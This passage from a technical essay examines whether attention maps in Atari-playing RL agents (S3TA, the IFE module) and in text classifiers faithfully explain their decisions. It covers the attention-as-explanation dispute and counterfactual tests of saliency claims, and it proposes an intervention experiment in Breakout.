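The last cell depends on pixels 48 to 83, but the drawing puts it over pixels 72 to 83. An object at pixel 50 could be the only reason the cell is bright, yet the bright strip would start 22 pixels away from it, about a quarter of the frame's width. Stretching the map always shifts it outwards from the middle, and the centre of a corner cell moves 12 pixels both horizontally and vertically.

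Pham and Cangelosi also describe a "one-to-many problem". The object at pixel 50 lies in the receptive fields of cells 2 to 6, whose strips run from pixel 24 to pixel 83. In two dimensions, up to 25 cells can contain information about one object, and which of them get the weight depends on training. This error is harder to correct than the stretching because it has no fixed direction.

The displacement formula explains little of what they saw in S3TA. That agent, built by Mott and colleagues, turns a 210-by-160 frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. The layers listed in its appendix would give only 24 by 18 unless they add a border around the image. If the border is even, neighbouring columns are 8 pixels apart in both the network and the drawing, so stretching the map over the frame shifts nothing sideways and moves it vertically by about 5 pixels at most. The displaced spots must therefore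 have another cause, such as the large receptive fields or the convolutional LSTM.

### Earlier corrections

Pham and Cangelosi overstate their novelty when they write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to "address and solve the spatial problem" in attention models for images. Yang and colleagues had already rejected simple stretching for an Atari agent and traced its attention back to individual pixels, and Nikulin and colleagues had drawn whole receptive fields.

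Researchers working on image classifiers had also noticed the problem. They often use class activation mapping, which shows where the last grid of a network supports a given label. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) replaced the usual stretching with a method that spreads each cell's value over the frame as a soft, round blob. This shape is based on an earlier finding that the pixels that actually influence a cell form a similar blob within the larger square of its receptive field. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that a simple match between grid cells and pixels is not guaranteed.

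Drawing the map correctly doesn't require a new network. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) points out that a convolutional network that adds no border has an exact mapping from each cell back to the image. The usual Atari network is of this kind, so anyone can redraw its 49 cells in the right places. But this may achieve little, as the paper's own example shows. Its network has receptive fields 200 pixels wide and a step of 8, which gives a 4 by 4 grid for an image 224 pixels wide. Stretching this grid over the image would misplace the centre of the first cell by 72 pixels. Drawing the cells correctly would fix that, but the 16 squares would nearly coincide because each covers most of the image.

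Pham and Cangelosi's main contribution is to make the receptive fields small and separate, so that a correctly placed attention map is also precise.

### One mask between two kinds of layers

The IFE has two parts, Human-Understandable Encoding and Agent-Friendly Encoding, and the mask comes at the end of the first. According to Pham and Cangelosi's network diagram, the first part applies filters 3 pixels wide in steps of 3 to an 84-by-84 frame, giving a 28-by-28 grid, which filters 2 cells wide in steps of 2 then reduce to 14 by 14. Because the step equals the filter's width in both layers, neighbouring filters never overlap, and each of the 196 cells depends on its own square of 6 by 6 pixels. That is about 0.5% of the frame, compared with 18% for a cell in the usual network. With $L = S$, both brackets in the displacement formula are zero.

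Two fully connected layers turn each cell's vector $z_i$ into a raw score $e_i$. Softmax turns the 196 scores into weights, and the agent multiplies each vector by its weight $\alpha_i$:

$$z_i^{\text{masked}} = \alpha_i z_i$$

This is close to the FLS module with a softmax in place of SoftPlus. The agent doesn't add up the masked vectors, so the grid keeps its layout and needs no position codes. It also has one map instead of S3TA's four.

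The agent-friendly part consists of ordinary overlapping layers, which in the main version are a max-pooling layer, two residual blocks (groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input) and another pooling layer. These layers mix information from different cells, but only after the mask is applied, so the mixing can't misalign the attention weights with the pixels.

Pham and Cangelosi include this part because they expect an agent with only non-overlapping filters to learn less efficiently. They say such filters lose "parameter sharing", which isn't quite right, since a non-overlapping filter still applies the same weights at every position. A more likely problem is that the grid's borders cut an object into pieces that change whenever it moves by a pixel or two. Overlapping layers after the mask can rejoin the pieces.

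### Scores on 57 games

Pham and Cangelosi put the IFE into a version of Rainbow designed to train quickly with a larger image network (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021, *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*). They trained this agent and three others for 50 million frames per game. Of the other three, one has no attention, one computes the mask after overlapping layers, and one has only the human-understandable part.

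Their paper reports a median of 944.36% and a mean of 157.21% for the IFE over 57 games. The two columns are almost certainly swapped, because a few games with enormous scores normally pull the mean on Atari far above the median. Schmidt and Schmied's own agent, for example, had a median of 205.7% and a mean of 1,174.2% over 53 games. The table below corrects the order.

| Agent | Median human-normalised score | Mean |
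|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, no attention | 139.75% | 922.43% |
| Mask after overlapping layers | 145.99% | 955.48% |
| Human-understandable part only | 133.52% | 896.16% |
| Full IFE | 157.21% | 944.36% |

Pham and Cangelosi reasonably call the IFE's performance comparable to that of the overlapping version, since its median is 8% higher and its mean 1% lower. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, and small details of the evaluation can make as large a difference. Schmidt and Schmied found that saving and testing twice as many snapshots of an agent during training raised its apparent performance by about 10%.

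The agent with only the human-understandable part has the lowest median and mean, as they predicted, but trails the agent without attention by only 6 points in the median and 26 in the mean. Without a measure of the spread, these gaps are weak evidence for the "dilemma" between interpretability and performance that motivates the design, and better evidence that a precise mask reduces performance only a little. The agent without attention is weaker than Schmidt and Schmied's published one, although the different sets of games may account for part of that gap.

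### Six games against S3TA

To measure data efficiency, they compared the IFE with S3TA on Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Defender and Breakout. The IFE had a median score of 1,549.71% and a mean of 1,969.82%, compared with 1,513.4% and 1,796.6% for S3TA. They report that S3TA needed 200 million frames of training, four times as many as the IFE.

The lack of public code for S3TA doesn't explain why they used only six games. Their S3TA median and mean match those of the scores Mott and colleagues published for these games to within a point, so they could have used the published scores for the other 51 too. On all 57 games, S3TA's median was 407.1% and its mean 1,649.0%, against 157.21% and 944.36% for the IFE. Space Invaders, Defender and Breakout supply 88% of S3TA's six-game mean, so the six-game comparison depends heavily on a few games.

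The 57-game figures aren't a fair test of data efficiency either, since S3TA trained for longer. A fair test would compare the agents after equal numbers of frames, and the training curves that Mott and colleagues published for 55 games might allow a rough version without retraining. The result shows that an agent with the IFE can match S3TA on some games with less training, but it doesn't separate the effect of the IFE from that of Rainbow, which learns differently from S3TA.

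### Maps judged by eye

To assess spatial accuracy, Pham and Cangelosi laid the IFE's masks over five consecutive inputs from Pong and Enduro and compared them with the overlapping version's masks. The IFE's masks stay on the ball or the car, while the overlapping version's look blurred and shifted. The researchers also compared their masks with S3TA's published videos in other games. They did not measure any distances, but a researcher could use the object positions in the game's memory to compute how far the brightest cell lies from the ball over thousands of frames.

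The arithmetic guarantees that each weight applies to the 36 pixels under it, so the claim of accuracy doesn't depend on these pictures. The claim of interpretability has no such guarantee. Pham and Cangelosi acknowledge that there is no standard benchmark for interpretability, and write that they can "intuitively claim" clear and accurate masks for all 57 games. This is the designers' own judgement of plausibility. A stronger test would have been to have people predict an agent's next move from a map without knowing which agent had produced it.

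The figure of 57 games also needs qualifying, because in some games the agent got stuck in a poor strategy, such as doing nothing, and its masks became blurred. The researchers then ran several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, so someone who trains the agent only once may get an unreadable map. The blurred masks are mildly encouraging, though, because they suggest that a clear mask depends at least partly on what the agent has learned.

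Another of their experiments points in the opposite direction. They ran an agent trained on Krull on Hero, and vice versa, and found that the masks still highlighted sensible things. They conclude that the agent transferred some of its knowledge and that the mask remains reliable on unfamiliar input. But an agent trained only on Krull has had no chance to learn what matters in Hero. Its mask probably looks sensible there because characters and objects stand out from a plain background, and a network that scores each small square separately can easily pick out squares that differ from the rest. This could also be why the mask looks sensible in the game the agent was trained on. They give no scores for the transferred agents, so it is also unknown whether the highlighted objects helped them play.

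Running an untrained IFE on the same frames would show how much of the masks' clarity comes from the design alone. Huber and colleagues ran a similar check on post hoc saliency maps.

### Small weights before further layers

Pham and Cangelosi write that the masked grid contains high values in important places and negligible ones elsewhere. They did not test whether the small values have a negligible effect on later layers. A flat mask over 196 cells would give each cell a weight of 0.005, so those layers have to work with small numbers in any case.

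Max pooling keeps the largest number in each channel from a block of neighbouring cells, so a dim cell can still contribute if it has the largest number in one channel. For example, a bright cell with a weight of 0.3 and a neighbour with a weight of 0.01 might each supply the largest number in one of their two channels.

| | Weight | Channels before the mask | Channels after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
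| Bright cell | 0.3 | 2, 0 | 0.6, 0 |
| Dim cell | 0.01 | 1, 5 | 0.01, 0.05 |
| After max pooling | | | 0.6, 0.05 |

The second channel now carries only the dim cell's information. If the next layer gives that channel a weight 20 times as large as the first channel's, the dim cell contributes 1.0 and the bright cell contributes 0.6. Zeros like the bright cell's are common because the layer before the mask replaces all negative numbers with zero. It is unknown whether trained agents weight channels this way, but the design doesn't prevent it. Even with exact placement, a bright cell may matter only to the value estimate, because the single mask comes before Rainbow splits each Q-value into a state value and advantages.

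### Time and the A3C trial

The mask aligns with the pixels in space but not in time. The Rainbow agent receives four frames at once, taken four game frames apart, so the oldest is a fifth of a second older than the newest. Each cell combines the same square from all four. Pham and Cangelosi note that the mask shows a trail when a ball moves. Part of the trail lies over squares that are empty in the displayed frame.

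They also put the IFE into A3C with an LSTM, which receives only one greyscale frame at a time. This removes the trail, but the LSTM brings back the bypass through memory. They show masks from eight games, including Pong, Breakout and Boxing, and the bright areas again lie on the important objects. They tested only a few games and didn't evaluate how efficiently the agent learns. The module can therefore be used in a second kind of agent, but these tests add no evidence about what that agent's actions depend on.

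### The missing intervention

The paper reports no experiment that alters the image or the mask to test whether the agent relies on the bright cells. Comparing the scores of agents with and without overlapping filters doesn't answer this because the agents were trained differently, and swapping the games Krull and Hero doesn't either because it changes the whole image at once.

Such experiments would be much cleaner with this design than on S3TA, where information about one object spreads over many cells. In the IFE, an 8-by-8-pixel object lies in at most nine cells, and no other cell's vector contains anything about it. A researcher could set those nine weights to zero while leaving the object on the screen. In the Rainbow version, which has no LSTM, the object could then affect the action only through its small influence on the other cells' softmax weights. Keeping the other weights at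 the values they would have without the object would remove that influence too. Setting the weights of nine dark cells to zero in the same way would measure how much the later layers recover from small weights. Pham and Cangelosi have published their code, so a researcher wouldn't have to rebuild the agent.

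## Can attention weights count as an explanation? The dispute and the outside tests

Most of the tests described so far came from the people who built the agent. The best-known argument over whether attention weights explain a model was in language processing, where three pairs of researchers published experiments on it in 2019. Their models read text instead of frames, but have a bottleneck like S3TA's. A network turns each word into a vector, softmax gives each word a weight, and the layer that makes the prediction receives the text only as a weighted sum of these vectors. The bottleneck argument should therefore apply to them too.

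### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that processes each word on its own.

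They measured each word's importance by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. They compared this ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives averages for five of their data sets, with a range where the two classes differ.

| Task | BiLSTM | Each word on its own |
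|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Deleting one word at a time gave similar results for the BiLSTM. The two importance measures also agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

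Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else the same. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on the word "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. When they moved the weight to other words, including "was", the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the probability by a median of 0.006.

They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital notes. When the model found diabetes,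 a few words probably determined the prediction, and moving the weights away from them did change it.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a model's own attention step might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation. They also do not treat their measures of importance as ground truth.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker requirement, that the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors entering the attention step, regardless of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's label for the text changed. The threshold test on S3TA used the same operation, but Serrano and Smith removed the items with high weights.

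They trained models to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. In their main models, the final attention step usually weighted ten or fewer sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight generally changed the output more than removing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the predicted label. Several sentences in a question can each be enough to show that it is about sport, so a model may not need any particular one.

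Next, they removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. For each of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention step, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In many cases, they had to remove a large share of the items, including many with small weights, before the label changed.

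Models with recurrent layers kept their label the longest, which suggests that these layers spread the decisive information over many words. Models that combined only neighbouring words changed their label much sooner, and models that did not mix information between words changed it sooner still. In the models with no mixing, attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better. Similarly, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights matched other measures much better when each word's vector came from that word alone.

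### Weights that a trained model can reach

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of the step that computes them, although training adjusts that step together with the rest of the model. They had also searched separately for each text, which leaves a lot of freedom. The film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the weights for all the words in a review feed into a single number, so it is not surprising that many different sets of weights give the same prediction.

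Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models that give every word the same weight. The table compares these models with normal ones on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

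In the last three tasks, attention made almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that these tasks can't settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the last two. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. On the diabetes task, the weights for texts without diabetes varied a lot across these models, which makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

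They then trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. Its loss for each text is

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the new and original models, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their weights. The first term penalises different predictions, the second rewards different weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In all four remaining tasks they found a model with an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original weights and no loss of accuracy. Alternative weights are therefore within reach of a trained model, although not as far from the original as the separate search had suggested.

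Finally, they tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own and has to combine the words using those weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
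| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the alternatives on every dataset except anaemia, where the two were level. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives, because Wiegreffe and Pinter used a larger $\lambda$ here than for the models that matched the original's accuracy. On diabetes, the score of the model that supplied the alternative weights had dropped from 0.775 to 0.690. But on IMDB the model trained to differ was as accurate as the original, and its weights were still much less useful.

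This is good evidence that normal training puts weight on words that matter to the task. It is weaker evidence about which words the model used, because it compares the map with what is important in general, as does matching an agent's map to human gaze. The trained alternative is also limited as evidence against the original map, because it is a different model. Two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, each with a map that is faithful to its own computation.

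### Where the dispute stands

Later work has narrowed the claims on both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such alternative models for question answering and sentence inference, but could not get them to produce different weights. Many of the original demonstrations used tasks with two possible answers, where different weights can easily give the same output. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticised the method itself, arguing that a model that has to copy the original's predictions, mistakes included, will tend to exploit similar patterns in the data and so have similar weights. It also argued that researchers can't tell whether very different weights are misleading or another valid explanation unless they know which explanations would be reasonable for a text.

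Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether the explanation needs to be plausible or faithful. They accepted that the alternative weights are a reason to hesitate before treating a map as the only faithful account of a prediction.

The dispute was unresolved by 2026, but some researchers now make a more modest claim for the weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes them as "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use". The paper examines language models that sometimes use a word they have been told not to use. Where failures were most common, the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the phrase "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages over many layers and heads did not distinguish failures from successes, but they could hide a difference in a single head. The experiments on robot policies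 also support the more modest claim, since blocking the highlighted route sometimes did limited damage.

### What carries over to an agent

The language models had a bottleneck too, yet Jain and Wallace could change their attention weights drastically without changing the prediction. A bottleneck alone therefore doesn't show that an agent's attention map is faithful.

The finding about mixing probably applies best to the agents, because it concerns what happens before the attention step, where the agents also differ.

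| Mixing before the attention step | Language models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole input | Recurrent layers | S3TA, over several steps |
| Between neighbours | Convolution over nearby words | DARQN, FLS |
| None | Each word on its own | AttentionAgent, the IFE |

On this evidence, the weights should be most reliable in the bottom row. But the comparison is loose, because the language models summed their weighted vectors, while the IFE passes the whole grid to further layers and AttentionAgent passes on only positions.

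The finding that alternative weights exist also carries over, and for S3TA counting is enough to show it. One head has 540 weights, and its answer has 184 numbers. Keeping the answer unchanged imposes 184 conditions on the weights, and requiring them to add up to 1 imposes another. This leaves at least 540 − 185 = 355 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the answer. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions gives another valid map. Every frame therefore has infinitely many maps that give exactly the same answer, whatever the agent has learned.

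But such maps may look nearly the same as the original. Moving all the weight off the ball would be hard, because vectors from other cells would have to average out to the ball's, including its position code. The agent also can't produce most of these maps. For a given grid, a head's map depends only on its query, which has only 72 numbers, so normally no query but the original can satisfy all 184 conditions. A fairer search would therefore look for a different query that leads to the same action. This would at least partly respect Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because the agent's own attention step would compute the map.

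Their test with equal weights is easy to apply to agents, but the results need careful interpretation. Mask A3C scored about the same with and without its masks in most games, so by their criterion those games are poor test cases. Yet the trained agents' performance collapsed when Itaya and colleagues inverted the policy mask. An agent trained with attention can therefore depend on it heavily even if the same design could play well without it. Training with equal weights tests only whether the design needs attention, so testing whether a trained agent relies on it requires changing that agent's attention weights.

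Two features of agents have no counterpart in the language experiments. The first is memory. A text classifier receives the whole text at once, so if shuffling the weights doesn't change the label, the classifier didn't need the original arrangement. An agent whose action stays the same after a shuffle may have acted on what it stored earlier. The output of the shuffled attention also enters the agent's memory, where it may change an action several steps later. One unchanged action is therefore weak evidence about the map, and researchers have to follow the agent for several steps.

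The second is that an agent acts again and again, and each action affects the frames that follow. Jain and Wallace allowed the output to change by 0.01 and called the predictions equivalent. If the probabilities of an agent's actions shifted by that much at every step, the chance that it would choose differently at least once in 100 steps could be as high as

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

S3TA takes 100 steps in less than seven seconds of play. A single different move may be harmless or may lose the ball, so equivalence on single frames doesn't guarantee equivalent play. This favours tests run over whole games, such as the threshold test.

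### Turning a reading into a prediction

Researchers who interpret an agent's map usually claim more than was at issue in the language dispute. They claim that the agent has learned a concept, such as aiming at a gap in the bricks, and that this concept produces its behaviour. Atrey and colleagues found that 87% of the claims in their survey were of this kind. Some could not be tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could count against that.

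They therefore recommend stating, for each claim, which objects are bright, what the agent is supposed to have learned about them, and what behaviour should result. For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that the agent will move the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when it is in a different place.

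To check such predictions, they changed the state of the game with ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as a blur, alters the pixels but not the game. A change that preserves meaning alters the game but keeps the relevant relation, as when a researcher mirrors the whole board. A "fat-hand" change affects more than intended. For example, moving the player to test one idea also changes its distance from everything else.

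Their agent had no memory or attention step, and they made three kinds of post hoc map for it. When they shifted the bricks in Breakout, the tunnel became dimmer on the maps to the left and brighter to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness had depended largely on where the tunnel was, so the claim about aiming failed. The map may still have correctly shown that the agent was sensitive to one part of the screen, and the mistake may have been in how people interpreted it.

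The Amidar results can be read similarly, since altering the displayed score lowered the agent's reward but hardly changed the map. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. For one type of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call these results statistically insignificant for all but one alteration, but their own table shows the opposite. The correlations are weak in either case. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they did not show which changes to it would do the most harm.

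The researchers tested whether enemies in Amidar are brighter on the map when they are nearby. Over one episode, only one of the five enemies showed this relationship, and it was weak, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlations for all five were between −0.06 and 0.04, so the weak relationship probably came from something else that changed during the game.

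Atrey and colleagues did not apply this procedure to an agent with built-in attention. The closest examples for the agents described above are Mott and colleagues' pasted fish and Itaya and colleagues' full oxygen gauge, though each is a single sequence from the designers' own tests. Tang and colleagues changed the game far more systematically, but they did so to find out how well their agent coped, not to test a claim based on its attention map.

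### Measuring brightness by object

Such tests are difficult partly because a map has thousands of pixels, while the claims being tested are about objects. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the brightness of each object's pixels and averages over 50 inputs to get a profile of each object's share, such as 60% for the bricks. Beylier and colleagues use "attention" for the brightness of these post hoc maps, since their agents have no attention step.

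They trained ten agents with each of four standard algorithms and tracked the profiles during training. In Breakout, all the agents at first became more sensitive to the ball and the paddle. Agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN later became more sensitive to the bricks again, and the bricks' share of the profile reached about 60%. For agents trained with PPO and A2C, that share stayed at about 20%. Three of the four algorithms scored around 400, so scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

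The profile suggests a prediction: changing the bricks should do more harm to the agents that depend on them. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and −1 if the agent earns nothing. It approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, they changed the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so the damage came from changing the bricks in particular and not from the number of altered pixels.

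The algorithms differ in many ways, so something other than sensitivity to bricks might make DQN fragile. To address this, Beylier and colleagues varied only the size of the memory from which DQN replays old experience during training. Larger memories raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller memories coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

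They linked the profile to agents' choices in a modified Pong with a second ball. They trained agents under two sets of rules, one in which hitting the second ball earned a point and one in which it earned nothing. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share in their profile. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

The same design would suit agents with built-in attention. A researcher would train several agents, compute each object's share of attention from the agent's own map, and predict which agents' performance would drop most if that object changed. Softmax weights already add up to 1, so they give shares directly. The IFE would be the easiest to start with, because each of its weights corresponds to its own small square of pixels. In S3TA, assigning a weight to a single object would often be arbitrary.

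A profile averaged over many frames can't show whether the map was right on a particular frame. The profile also depends on how the map is made. On the modified Pong games, the three alternative types of map put more than 60% of their brightness on the background, although they reproduced the main results. Claims about a moment in the game, such as a trip wire, need to be tested at that moment.

### A test for the trip wire in Breakout

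In the three-part form, Mott and colleagues claim that in Breakout a line on the ball's path is bright, that the agent has learned to use the ball's arrival there as a signal, and that the paddle should start moving when the ball arrives. A test has to distinguish this from the possibilities that the agent reacts to the ball's height or that it computed earlier when to move.

To test the claim, a researcher would define a trip wire in numbers before examining any results. For example, it could be a strip at most two cells deep that holds at least half of one head's weight and that the ball will reach within five steps. The researcher would then let the agent play normally and collect 200 moments that fit the definition, with the paddle at rest and not yet under the ball. They would save the game and the states of both LSTMs at each moment, and restore them before every condition.

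Five conditions would then start from each saved moment:

1. **Nothing changed.** The ball is still short of the line.
2. **Ball moved onto the line.**
3. **Ball moved past the end of the line.** It jumps the same distance as in condition 2 and lands at the same height, on the same side of the paddle.
4. **Ball moved onto the line, line removed from the map.** The researcher sets the weights along the line to zero in all four heads and rescales the others.
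5. **Ball moved onto the line, other weights removed.** The researcher removes the same total weight from cells away from both the line and the ball.

Conditions 2 and 3 change the image, and conditions 4 and 5 also change the map. The jump is unnatural and conflicts with the agent's memory of the ball. But conditions 2 and 3 share this problem, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. The three accounts of the paddle's movement make different predictions for the next few steps.

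| Condition | The line is the signal | The ball's height is the signal | Memory sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing changed | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 2. Ball on the line | Moves | Moves | Stays |
| 3. Ball past the end of the line | Stays | Moves | Stays |
| 4. Ball on the line, line removed | Stays | Moves if other cells show the ball | Stays |
| 5. Ball on the line, other weights removed | Moves | Moves | Stays |

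The researcher would record the policy's probability of moving towards the ball, and whether the paddle moves that way within the next four steps. The trip-wire claim requires two results. The paddle must move towards the ball much more often in condition 2 than in condition 3, which would show that the agent treats the line differently from other places at the same height. It must also do so much more often in condition 5 than in condition 4, which would show that the information reaches the policy through the bright cells.

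Real results would probably be less tidy than the table. Moving the ball changes the keys, so the bright line may move too, and the researcher should record how often it does instead of discarding those moments. Receptive fields overlap, so the ball also influences cells around the line. To account for this, the researcher should repeat condition 4 with margins of one, two and three cells around the line. If the paddle stops responding only with the wider margins, the map was bright in roughly the right place but marked too narrow an area.

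With 200 moments, the standard error of each percentage is at most 3.5 points, so a 20-point difference between two conditions would be easy to detect. The moments should come from many separate games, since moments from the same game resemble each other. Running all five conditions for four steps from each moment takes 4,000 steps, or less than five minutes of play. Training the agents takes much more computation, and one agent would not be enough, because the same design can give very different results in two experiments, as it did on Seaquest.
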